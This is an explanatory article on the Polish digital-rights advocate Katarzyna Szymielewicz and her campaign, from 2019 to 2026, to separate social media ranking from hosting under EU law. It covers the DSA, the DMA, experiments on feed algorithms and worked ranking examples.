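# Katarzyna Szymielewicz on big-tech power and social media interoperability

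## From control over data to separating ranking from hosting, up to 2021

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and digital-rights advocate who leads the Panoptykon Foundation, a non-governmental organisation in Warsaw. She argues that a few companies control too much of what people see online, and that this endangers both democracy and personal autonomy. She proposes legally requiring the largest social media platforms to let independent providers select and order the posts users see, while the platforms continue to store those posts. In 2019 she mainly wanted people to be able to see and correct the data that companies held about them, but by 2021 she was campaigning for an amendment to EU law that would have opened ranking to outside providers.

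Szymielewicz was an associate at the international law firm Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009, specialising in data protection and other regulatory matters, according to the biography attached to her talk *Users' Privacy Is in Your Hands!* She co-founded Panoptykon in 2009. According to UODO, the Polish data protection authority, Panoptykon's founders were young lawyers who objected to treating new technology as a universal cure for social problems, and they began as a watchdog, monitoring draft laws on technology and the use of citizens' data. In 2012 she became vice-president of European Digital Rights, an association of such groups. She has also sat on a civic advisory board to Poland's minister of digital affairs, according to her profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

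### How a platform orders a feed

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or accounts a user sees. On a large platform, the process starts with recording what people do deliberately, such as posting, searching and liking, and what they do without much thought, such as lingering on a video or opening the app at a certain hour. The platform compares each person's records with those of other users to build a profile, an estimate of that person's interests and habits.

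When the user opens the app, the system gathers a pool of candidate posts and predicts, for each one, how likely this particular user is to click, watch, react or comment. It then combines the predictions into a score. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 20. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.4. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.85, so it appears higher. Whatever the user does next becomes new data, and the cycle repeats. This process is called engagement-based ranking, and a platform can do it without asking people what sort of feed they want.

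The commercial reason is advertising, since the longer people stay, the more attention the platform can sell. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, a two-part essay from 2026, Szymielewicz writes that engagement often correlates negatively with quality, because outrage and sensational language keep people clicking. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argues in *Taming Big Tech* (2021) that a platform that earns money from attention has no incentive to show users anything beyond the small portion of available content that holds them longest. ARTICLE 19 says one can argue from this that engagement ranking narrows the range of material each person sees. A much stronger claim would need measurements of actual feeds.

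Network effects discourage dissatisfied users from leaving a social network. The network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, so a person who leaves gives up contacts as well as software. Even if a whole circle of friends disliked Instagram's feed, each of them would lose by being the first to leave. Large platforms have other advantages too. As ARTICLE 19 points out, one more user costs them almost nothing, and a company that runs several services can pool data that a newcomer cannot collect. A large platform can therefore let the quality of its ranking fall without losing many users.

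Interoperability, the ability of different services to work together, weakens this hold, and it comes in several kinds that do quite different jobs.

Horizontal interoperability lets users of one network communicate with users of another. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How social media interoperability could restore user choice* gives the example of telephones, where a Vodafone customer can ring a friend on O2. In the same way, someone could join a rival to Instagram and still follow everyone on Instagram.

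Vertical interoperability lets an outside provider run a service on top of a platform, as when a budgeting app reads a customer's bank account. The British Open Banking programme required the nine largest retail banks to agree on a common programming interface, and hundreds of small firms then built services on it for more than 4 million individuals and small businesses, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *From 'walled gardens' to open meadows* (2021). The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2024) describes a version for social networks in which the incumbent would maintain the network infrastructure and third parties would curate the content it carries.

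Client-to-service interoperability lets people reach a platform through an app that someone else made. Szymielewicz gives the example of independent apps for reading Reddit and Twitter.

Large platforms already permit some vertical interoperability when it suits them. Facebook let outside developers build apps because apps made Facebook more useful and often brought it more data. But the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that platforms often use technical and legal limits to stop outsiders from competing with them. A rival ranking service would compete with the platform, so its supporters looked to legislation.

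### Three layers of a profile

In 2019 Szymielewicz focused mainly on the profile. She told that year's Internet Health Report from Mozilla that she had grown tired of hearing that people choose to publish their data and so have no cause for complaint. In response, she devised a three-layer picture, which Panoptykon published in March 2019 and the business news site Quartz carried as *Your digital identity has three layers*.

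The first layer holds what a person knowingly supplies, such as profile details, posts, private messages, search queries and uploaded photos. The second holds observations of behaviour, including real-time location, time spent on an article, typing speed and finger movements on a screen. Some of these reveal relationships regardless of what people post, for example when two phones are regularly in the same place overnight. The third layer holds conclusions that algorithms draw by comparing the first two layers with data about other people. These are guesses about things the person would be unlikely to volunteer, such as an illness, an addiction or an approaching separation.

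Users can manage only the first layer. They can avoid posting, encrypt messages or block trackers, but they have no settings for what a company infers. In Quartz, Szymielewicz worried largely about error and unfairness. A bank or an employer may trust the profile over the person, and someone with unusual habits may lose a loan or a job because a statistical pattern that fits most people doesn't fit them. The profiling company has little reason to correct a single case as long as its predictions are right on average.

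At that point she proposed only that companies disclose the profiles and ask people about themselves instead of guessing, then accept their answers. She thought this could also help advertisers by giving them more accurate information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, provided legal support. It had applied since May 2018 and gave people a right to see the data that companies held about them, including marketing profiles.

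Szymielewicz knew that compliance was the weak point. She told the Internet Health Report that companies answering access requests withheld behavioural observations and data generated by their own algorithms, which were the second and third layers. In January 2019, the Panoptykon Foundation had filed a complaint against Google over access to data. By April, the Polish authority had passed that complaint to Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters, and a related one against the advertising body IAB Europe to Belgium. Panoptykon welcomed the referrals as a chance for change across the EU, although they left the outcome to two foreign regulators.

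### From the profile to the feed

Szymielewicz published a manifesto in the same year. She later described it in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* as a call to reinvent the internet's "broken data ecosystem" and put users back in control of their experience. "Making AI work for humans", a chapter she wrote with the technologist Amir Baradaran and the lawyer Richard Whitt, describes in more detail what such a redesign might involve. It appeared in the Rockefeller Foundation's *AI+1* (2020), a collection that grew out of a meeting in October 2019.

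The three authors proposed separating the storage of data from its analysis. Platforms would have to offer a standardised application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program requests data from another. An independent regulator would control the API's structure. People could then check their data, take it to a competing network, or leave it where it was and have somebody else analyse it.

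If the third layer does most of the harm, and a right of access barely covers it, one answer is to let someone other than the platform interpret the data. The chapter, on the Rockefeller Foundation's website, describes a possible newsfeed that stops at ten in the evening, another without violent content, and a third fact-checked by an independent news agency. A developer could ask users which news they wanted and build a feed from the answers. Some developers might also need to read the statistical models that Facebook had built for its own use, and they would have to convince a regulator that competition or the public interest justified this access. The authors compared the procedure to eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public purposes.

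Much of the chapter describes other ideas: trusted intermediaries who would owe their clients a duty of loyalty, as a buyer's agent does in a house sale, and personal AI assistants that would filter newsfeeds and negotiate with websites. The authors thought their solutions were too immature even to prototype. They expected little from new regulation, which they called "neither fast nor forceful enough". They also expected little from breaking up the companies, since the same incentives would produce the same problems. Their plan left open whether regulation or market forces would compel the platforms to cooperate.

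By 2021 Szymielewicz had settled on regulation, and the social media feed had become central to her argument. She still used the three layers. In the Mozilla Foundation's *What Does AI Know About Me?*, which Panoptykon listed that September, she used them to explain how algorithms get the information for their decisions, which now included what appears in a social media feed as well as mortgages and university places. Her demand had changed more than her analysis of the problem. Control over the feed requires a say in what the ranking is for, because someone who corrects a mistaken profile still receives a feed that the platform has ranked for engagement, perhaps more effectively now that the profile is accurate.

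### Unbundling as a competition remedy

ARTICLE 19 gave this demand its most careful legal form in 2021, when it argued that large platforms bundle two services. One is hosting, which means keeping a user's profile with its pictures, videos and other uploads. The other is content curation, which means deciding which content to present to users, in what order and how often. Unbundling would require the platform to offer the two separately. In an example that the campaign coalition People vs Big Tech uses, a person opening an Instagram account would choose whether Instagram or another company provides the curation.

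ARTICLE 19 recommended functional separation, under which the company would run hosting and ranking as separate services without having to sell either. It could still offer its own ranking in competition with others. Liability rules for illegal content would not change. The duty would apply only to platforms with significant market power, which a regulator would assess using factors such as user numbers, worldwide turnover and the platform's role in controlling access to the market.

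An outside provider would get access to the platform on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, and the platform could not change those terms on its own in a way that wiped out the provider's investment. The provider might use the platform's API or connect its own. ARTICLE 19 wanted the law to state the duty and a regulator to settle the details afterwards with independent experts, civil society and the platforms. It saw a risk that incumbents would capture standard-setting.

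Most people leave default settings alone, so ARTICLE 19 proposed that users should have to actively choose to stay with the platform's own ranking. Otherwise, a platform could technically comply with the rule but lose almost no users, by enrolling everyone automatically and hiding the alternatives in a menu.

The competition argument for unbundling is that offering hosting and curation together protects the platform, because users who get both from one company do not look for curation elsewhere. Competitors can then reach those users only by building a whole new network, and network effects defeat most attempts. Once the law requires platforms to separate the two services, a newcomer needs only a better ranking service, and its customers keep their contacts. ARTICLE 19 pointed to telecommunications, where regulators had long used unbundling to bring new firms into markets that depended on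 one company's network. It also thought unbundling less intrusive than the alternatives. A regulator that tells platforms which content to promote is making decisions about speech, whereas under unbundling users make the choice and the regulator enforces the terms of access.

ARTICLE 19 acknowledged two difficulties, one of which is privacy. Opening the platform sends personal data to more companies. A feed consists largely of other people's posts, so the curator that one user picks will also handle information about contacts who never picked it. ARTICLE 19 proposed limiting outside curators strictly to the data that interoperability requires and defining in advance what each company is responsible for.

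The other is money, because advertising pays for the present system and a new curator that relied on advertising would have the same reason to maximise engagement. ARTICLE 19 hoped for different business models, conceded that they might be less competitive in the short term, and suggested temporary public funding. This is probably the weakest part of the case, since unbundling lets other kinds of ranking enter the market but somebody still has to pay for them. Besides competition, ARTICLE 19 asked for human rights standards that every curator, large or small, would have to meet.

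### The amendment to the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms, was the opportunity to turn the idea into law. The European Commission had proposed the act in December 2020. Szymielewicz and Panoptykon fought for an amendment that, as she summarises it in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, would have forced very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to allow third-party recommender systems.

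The Panoptykon Foundation was pressing several demands in 2021. In July the European Parliament's civil liberties committee backed protection by default against tracking and profiling, both in advertising and in the ranking of content. Panoptykon called this the first major improvement to the Commission's draft. But the committee was only giving an opinion. The internal market and consumer protection committee led work on the draft, and it had 1,313 pages of amendments to deal with before a vote planned for November. In September Panoptykon and 49 other organisations urged members of the Parliament to protect people from the harms of platforms' algorithms, a broader appeal than the call for outside recommender systems.

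In November, Panoptykon took up that call in a webinar on alternative recommender systems in the DSA, organised with ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the European Partnership for Democracy and moderated by Szymielewicz. It came shortly after the Facebook Files, press reports based on the company's leaked internal documents. The organisers saw these as confirmation that profitable recommender systems harmed vulnerable people and society at large. The Panoptykon Foundation (2021) proposed "radical structural change": separate hosting from curation, make outside systems interoperable with the platforms, and leave users free to choose.

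Her panel brought together people who would have had to make such a scheme work. It included Maria Luisa Stasi of ARTICLE 19, Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and Ian Brown, a specialist in interoperability and data protection. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, which was then amending the draft, also took part. Marc Faddoul represented a prospective supplier, YouChoose.ai, which the organisers listed as a provider of an alternative recommender system.

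The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022 without the amendment. The law does not require platforms to allow outside recommender systems, and its two main provisions on ranking still leave the ranking to the platform.

Article 27 concerns transparency and covers smaller platforms as well as the largest. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. It must also list any options users have for changing those parameters. If there are several options, the article's third paragraph requires the platform to let users switch between them at any time, using a function that is easy to reach from the feed itself. It does not require the platform to create more than one option.

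Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Listing posts by publication date or by overall popularity would satisfy the requirement.

Under the amendment, Facebook users could have handed control of their feed to a news agency or a public broadcaster and kept it personalised. Article 38 of the final law instead lets them choose between a feed personalised on Facebook's terms and one with no profiling. Facebook also designs the feed without profiling, and Szymielewicz would later judge the results to be poor. She had wanted users to set the terms of personalisation themselves. In an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, she asked whether the DSA and its companion competition law,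 the Digital Markets Act, could be enough to reset the rules for big technology companies without mandatory interoperability.

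## Trying to change the platforms' own algorithms, 2022 to early 2026

Without the 2021 amendment, Szymielewicz had to work with the DSA as the EU had passed it, which left ranking to the platforms but made the largest ones responsible for the effects of their ranking. From 2022 she and Panoptykon tried to use that responsibility to get the platforms to redesign their recommender systems.

Article 34 requires very large online platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include harm to civic discourse and elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and mental health. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce the risks they find and lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. Independent auditors check compliance, approved researchers can ask for internal data, and the European Commission can fine a company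 up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Article 25 bans platforms outright from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users.

None of these articles describes engagement-based ranking as a risk or a form of manipulation. Szymielewicz had to persuade the Commission that it was, and show what a platform could do instead.

### The Task Force and its briefings

Szymielewicz came up with the Recommender Systems Task Force in 2022. In *Grantee Spotlight*, an article for the funder Civitates, she describes it as an informal platform where organisations coordinated their projects and shared intelligence from Brussels. She says it was hard at first to get concrete products out of it, but that everything came together in 2023.

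The first briefing, Panoptykon and People vs. Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems*, appeared on 25 August 2023, the day the DSA's duties began to apply to nineteen designated services. In it, Szymielewicz and the Panoptykon lawyer Dorota Głowacka set out six hypotheses about how recommender systems do harm. One is that platforms amplify "borderline" material, which comes close to breaking their rules, because people engage with it. Another is that platforms give extra reach to users who provoke the strongest reactions, positive or negative. The other four concern favouritism towards some voices, personalisation that damages health, addictive features and discrimination. Each hypothesis comes with questions for the companies, such as how much weight a comment carries and whether people who choose a chronological timeline spend less time on the platform.

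The briefing cites a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, obtained by the Wall Street Journal, that attributed 64% of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. That figure concerns group suggestions, so it is weak evidence about the order of posts in a feed. Szymielewicz and Głowacka concede that researchers had too little data to verify causes, and that people still dispute how much of the harm comes from design rather than ordinary human behaviour. They hoped the platforms' risk assessments would settle the matter.

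The second briefing, People vs. Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment*, proposed nine changes to the interface, including controls over the signals that shape a feed. The third, People vs. Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, dealt with the settings people get if they touch nothing. Szymielewicz drafted it with input from four other experts, and its proposals are quite specific:

- The default feed would use only interests that people had declared and feedback they had given on purpose, for example by pressing "show me more". It would ignore how long they lingered on a video.
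- Ranking would favour relevance and credible sources over engagement.
- Users would get sliders (more local or more global, longer or shorter posts), a "hard stop" button to remove a category of content, and a button to reset the feed.
- Platforms would limit resharing and ask people to think before they share.
- Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications switched on by default would disappear.

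The briefing also recommended opening curation to outside services. It recommended that platforms test all these measures before adopting them, since any experiment with a complex system might cause new harm.

The coalition published the briefing in March 2024, three months before the European Parliament elections, with a letter in which more than a dozen organisations asked the Commission to make default feeds free of profiling and engagement ranking. In the press release, People vs. Big Tech's *Civil Society Groups Demand Social Media Platforms Go "Safe By Default"* (2024), Szymielewicz summarised the argument as "engagement = clickbait = disinfo". The Commission's election guidelines that month were narrower, suggesting, for example, that platforms show people less of the material that fact-checkers had found false.

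In May the coalition published a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. According to People vs. Big Tech's press release, 61% favoured ending profiling by default and 9% opposed it. The alternative offered was a feed based on what users decide they want to see, which is hard to object to, and results from three countries may not hold across the EU.

### The arguments from democracy and autonomy

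Szymielewicz makes two separate arguments against engagement-based ranking. Her argument about democracy, which she sets out most fully in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people, especially the young, get their political information from social media feeds.
2. Platforms order those feeds by predicted engagement, and the most engaging posts tend to be sensational, angry or divisive.
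3. Anyone who wants to mislead voters can write posts to suit that ranking.
4. Some elections are close enough for a small push to matter.
5. Engagement-based ranking therefore endangers democratic decisions, and platforms that serve as infrastructure for public debate should abandon it.

Szymielewicz cites the European Parliament's 2024 youth survey in support of the first premise. In that survey, social media was the main source of political information for people under 30, and 76% of respondents said they had encountered disinformation in the previous week. For the fourth premise, she points to Poland's last presidential election, where the winning margin was 1.8%.

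According to Poland Insight, Szymielewicz told the news agency Newseria that disinformation is "a great business for large platforms" and that she wanted both recommendations and advertising changed so that people see reliable material. *How to avoid the trap of algorithms*, an article in the daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that at a debate the newspaper organised, she called the platforms' algorithms one of the reasons for a deep crisis on the web.

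The autonomy argument doesn't depend on elections at all:

1. A platform infers what people want from what they do.
2. Much of what they do online is impulsive, and may conflict with what they would want on reflection.
3. The platform gives them no effective way to correct the inference.
4. The feed therefore serves impulses that its users might disown, and a company that builds its ranking on those impulses comes close to manipulating them.

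Szymielewicz takes the second premise from *Better Feeds*, a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington. The report describes a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills it, although the guest had been trying to eat better. A recommender system likewise treats clicks as evidence that a user wants more. In its *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025), the institute proposes that platforms by default optimise for "long-term user value", even if this reduces short-term engagement. It also wants companies to disclose the inputs and weights of their systems and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build them (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025).

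The analogy shows that engagement is ambiguous evidence. Some guests just like potato chips. A platform would need to ask people or follow them for longer to tell the two kinds apart.

Panoptykon had found some support for the third premise in 2021. A woman anxious about her health noticed that Facebook was showing her many advertisements about serious illness. The company had linked more than twenty illness-related interests to her profile. Panoptykon and a data scientist deleted these interests, but she kept getting almost as many of the advertisements, as Głowacka recounts in Civitates' *Platforms' algorithms and recommender systems are dangerous for democracy*. The case involved one user's account and concerned advertising, but it is a clear example of a control that didn't do what a user would expect.

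Szymielewicz thinks engagement ranking "may amount to" manipulation under Article 25 if platforms give people no real way to express considered preferences. The legal case looks difficult. She notes that the article does not cover practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR already covers, and those laws may cover much of what she objects to. A court would also have to accept that the order of posts is part of how a platform "operates" its interface.

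### Drones, emergency measures and Romania

On the night of 10 September 2025, around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Within hours, bots and fake accounts were blaming Ukraine. Szymielewicz quotes Michał Fedorowicz of Res Futura, a Polish collective that tracks disinformation, who said his team analysed around 200,000 mentions spreading the Russian narrative that night, or 200 to 300 a minute. At that rate, 200,000 mentions would take between eleven and seventeen hours, so either the figures are approximate or they cover more than the night itself. She uses the episode to show how vulnerable engagement-ranked platforms are. Fedorowicz's count is good evidence of a coordinated campaign but much weaker evidence about ranking, because it doesn't measure how many people saw the mentions or how many would have seen them in a chronological feed.

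Her American example better shows what platforms can do. Before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of inflammatory and misleading posts. For instance, it demoted posts in proportion to how likely they were to contain hate speech or incitement, as well as posts whose keywords matched claims of voter fraud. Facebook could evidently change its ranking quickly when it wanted to. Szymielewicz objects that outsiders still know very little about the changes or their effects, and that no democracy should leave such decisions to one company.

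The Commission could use the Romanian case to rule on the connection between ranking and elections. Călin Georgescu, a little-known, Russia-aligned candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 after a hugely influential TikTok campaign. Romanian intelligence services said foreign interference had helped the campaign. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, and the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, including manipulation of its recommender systems. Szymielewicz expected the proceedings to be a landmark test of how far a recommender system's design can itself cause harm.

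Two years later, in November 2026, the Commission had still not reached a decision, according to Veridica's Romanian television programme *Breaking Fake News*. On 8 October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said it was asking TikTok for a large amount of evidence and might also draw on other European elections, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians. Nobody has publicly separated the effect of TikTok's ranking from the effects of the bots and Georgescu's own appeal to voters.

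### What experiments on feed ranking have found

Unlike case studies, experiments can show what would have happened under a different ranking, at least for the people who take part. They support the second premise of the democracy argument better than its conclusion.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets it picked for them, which also supports the point about potato chips.

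In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues tested whether a chronological feed changes users' political attitudes. Working with Meta during the 2020 American election, they recruited more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random share of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

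This is awkward for Szymielewicz, but Facebook introduced its 63 emergency measures during the experiment, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024. They found that users saw less untrustworthy news while the measures were in force. Part of the time, then, Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who moved away from it did not shift back, probably because they kept following the conservative activists it had led them to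 follow. If so, switching the algorithm off, as Guess and colleagues did, may reveal little about the effects it had already had. Neither change significantly affected hostility between parties.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues left the algorithm on but changed where certain posts appeared in the feed. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension showed 1,256 X users more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. Users shown more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those shown fewer felt about two points warmer.

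So ranking can affect political attitudes, but only modestly, and not on every platform or in every period. None of these experiments shows that it has decided an election. The experiments are also limited because changing a few thousand feeds leaves politicians and publishers with the same incentives as before. Facebook adopted a new ranking metric in 2018 and came to give emoji reactions, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. *Fixing Recommender Systems* describes how European political parties then complained that they had to use "far more negative content than before" to reach people. If ranking does most of its damage by changing what politicians say, it also affects people with a chronological feed, and an experiment that compares individual users would miss most of the damage.

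### Bridging and credible news

One alternative to engagement-based ranking that Szymielewicz discusses is bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that people with different views respond to well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of left-wing readers and 2% of right-wing readers approve of one post, while 25% and 20% approve of another. Ranking by average approval puts the first post on top, with 31% against 22.5%. A simple bridging score might instead multiply the two rates, which puts the second post on top, with 0.05 against 0.012. *Safe by Default* proposes signals of this kind, such as positive feedback from users who are very unlike one another.

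Another option is to rank credible news outlets higher on political topics, using signs such as transparent ownership and editorial standards. Szymielewicz calls neither idea a simple fix. Someone has to define quality by public criteria that others can contest, which she says is "easier said than done". Bridging may give a low rank to an accurate report that embarrasses one party, because few of that party's supporters approve of it. Both methods also leave the platform in charge of the formula. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that ranking for long-term value could keep users for longer and so pay for itself, but Szymielewicz doubts that commercial incentives alone would lead platforms to make the change.

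### Why few people chose the feeds without profiling

Article 38 had already given users the option of a feed without profiling, but few used it. Platforms did not make these feeds the default and, according to Szymielewicz, filled them with posts in chronological order or whatever was trending, so the content was either irrelevant or very poor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found most of these feeds hard to reach and poorly understood, and many people who tried one went back to the engagement-ranked feed.

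The institute warns that companies can then say users prefer engagement ranking, when users have only compared it with a bad alternative. The experiment by Guess and colleagues gives this some support, since their chronological feed contained more untrustworthy material and people used it less. Szymielewicz concludes that people need both safer defaults and what she calls authentic personalisation, which the user starts and controls.

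Szymielewicz complained that platforms made the option to switch between feeds "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice didn't last, and she wanted the Commission to enforce Article 27(3), which covers such switching. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to respect the user's choice.

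### The limits of enforcement

The platforms' risk assessments did not settle the question of cause, though she and Głowacka had hoped in 2023 that they would. Civil society groups that read the first round found recycled material, a heavy emphasis on content moderation and unsupported claims about what the companies had done. The reports largely ignored design. Audits and researchers' access to data, which might have exposed such gaps, were still at an early stage when Szymielewicz wrote in early 2026.

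The Commission has since gone further on design, though not on elections. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive features, including infinite scroll, breached the DSA. TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). On 6 November the Commission made a preliminary finding against the recommender system itself. It said that the more people watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, and that this can harm their mental health (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). This is close to Szymielewicz's autonomy argument and suggests that Articles 34 and 35 can apply to ranking after all, though neither finding is final.

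Poland, meanwhile, was still arguing about how to apply the DSA. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed a first bill early in 2026, and the government split it in two. In September he signed the part making the head of the telecoms regulator UKE the national DSA coordinator, according to Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA*. It took effect on 6 November. A week later he vetoed the other part, a fast procedure for blocking illegal content, and called it "preventive censorship", according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026). The dispute has little effect on ranking, because the Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties of the largest platforms.

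Szymielewicz had stopped relying on enforcement alone before most of this happened. She expected the Commission to avoid risk, the courts to read the DSA conservatively once companies appealed, and the platforms to evade whatever requirements remained. Even a successful case would leave the same companies in control of the ranking, and outsiders would struggle to check what they had changed. She still wanted the Commission to use the DSA, but she wrote that if the EU could not force platforms to repair their recommender systems, it should fix the systems by "taking that power away from" the platforms.

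## The 2026 interoperability proposal and the Commission's decision

In the second part of *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, dated 23 February 2026, Szymielewicz explained how the EU could take that power away. Independent recommender systems would get access to posts on the largest platforms and to the social graph, the record of who follows whom. She draws on Sherif Elsayed-Ali and Robin Berjon, who use the term "algorithmic pluralism" for a choice among competing recommender systems. She has also written a working paper on how campaigners could use EU law to bring this about.

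The failed 2021 amendment had already included much of this. By 2026, however, the EU was reviewing one relevant law, drafting another and planning to revise a third, and Szymielewicz proposed a way to use each.

### Three laws that could open the feed

The most direct route is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition duties in advance for gatekeepers, the dominant companies that the Commission designates. Two of its articles require interoperability, but neither covers social networks. Article 7 requires horizontal interoperability for messaging, so WhatsApp and Messenger must let a smaller service exchange messages with their users if it asks. Under the vertical interoperability required by Article 6(7), companies such as Apple and Google must give outside developers free access to the same operating system and virtual assistant features that their own services use.

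Szymielewicz wants the EU to extend both to social networks. In its response to the Commission's consultation on the DMA, Panoptykon asked for this and for functional separation, which would let users of a dominant network replace its ranking algorithm with an independent service. Article 7 alone would let someone leave Instagram and keep in touch with friends there, but anyone who stayed would get the same feed as before. Supporters of extending Article 7 mainly want to help new networks enter the market, the case that the Brussels think tank Bruegel makes in *It's time for the European Union to rethink personal social networking* (2024).

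Extending Article 7 would take new legislation, but extending Article 6(7) might not. The French telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) points out that the DMA lets the Commission extend some duties to other services by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers in the original law. *Opening Social Media* (2026), an April paper by other advocates of interoperability, builds its case on this power. The Commission would first have to investigate the market, and could then act if it found, for example, that gatekeepers deny rivals a key input. The paper argues that the key input is the network itself (profiles, posts and the links between them) and that recommendation, moderation and search are separate services that gatekeepers have bundled with it. This is harder to argue than the paper suggests, because the DMA defines a social network as a place where people discover content "via chats,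 posts, videos and recommendations". A gatekeeper's lawyers would surely cite that definition to argue that recommendation is part of the service.

Szymielewicz also wanted consumer law to give people a right to use a platform through someone else's app. Existing law bans unfair commercial practices but doesn't create this right, so she wanted it included in the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a law on manipulative design and unfair personalisation that the Commission was still drafting when she wrote. She calls this client-to-service interoperability relatively easy to implement, and thinks a platform would find it much harder to manipulate people through an app it doesn't control. Such an app could switch off autoplay or hide suggested posts, but it could reorder only the posts the platform sent it.

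She also wanted the DFA to give people a say in what a recommender system optimises for. Consumer-law experts convened by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had recommended a right to "fair optimisation". Laurens Naudts and colleagues proposed their own version with the DSA in mind, a right to constructive optimisation. Article 38 of the DSA already guarantees a feed without profiling. As Szymielewicz describes it, the new right would also give users meaningful alternatives in how a recommender system works, including a choice of operator and personalised services that meet their expectations.

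Szymielewicz's fallback was the DSA. She wanted the Commission to enforce Article 27's rule on switching between feeds and to interpret the article more broadly to promote a choice of outside recommender systems. The text gives little support to that broader reading, because platforms must allow switching only if they already offer several options.

Her case is stronger under Article 35, which the Commission could use to issue guidance recommending a choice of outside curators to reduce systemic risk, though platforms could still try other means. At a minimum, she wanted users to be able to edit their profiles, decide which personal information a platform may use and train its algorithm on preferences that change over time. If the Commission found all this too far-fetched, the planned revision of the DSA could add real user control to Article 27.

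### One feed request, step by step

Szymielewicz leaves the engineering open. In one plausible design, a request for a feed would go through four steps:

1. Consent: in Instagram's settings, a user picks an outside curator and agrees to share certain data with it, such as the accounts she follows and the topics she has said she likes. She can withdraw her consent later.
2. Release of data: when she opens the app, Instagram gathers candidate posts and sends the curator their identifiers, with details such as author, date and topic, plus the data she agreed to share.
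3. Outside ranking: the curator scores the posts and returns the identifiers in its own order.
4. Display: Instagram removes posts that are illegal or come from accounts she has blocked, and shows the rest in the curator's order, with its own advertising in between.

In an example with invented numbers, the curator has two scores for each of three candidate posts. One is predicted engagement, and the other is considered value, an estimate of how worthwhile the user would find the post on reflection. The curator weights value at 0.7 and engagement at 0.3.

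| Post | Engagement | Considered value | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outrage | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 |
| Friend's news | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 |
| Local reporting | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.63 = 0.72 |

Ranking by engagement alone would put the outrage first and the local reporting last. The curator's formula reverses that order, but the top two are almost tied, so the result is sensitive to the weights. With value weighted at 0.6 and engagement at 0.4, the friend's news ranks first. If the weight on value drops below 0.4, the outrage ranks first again.

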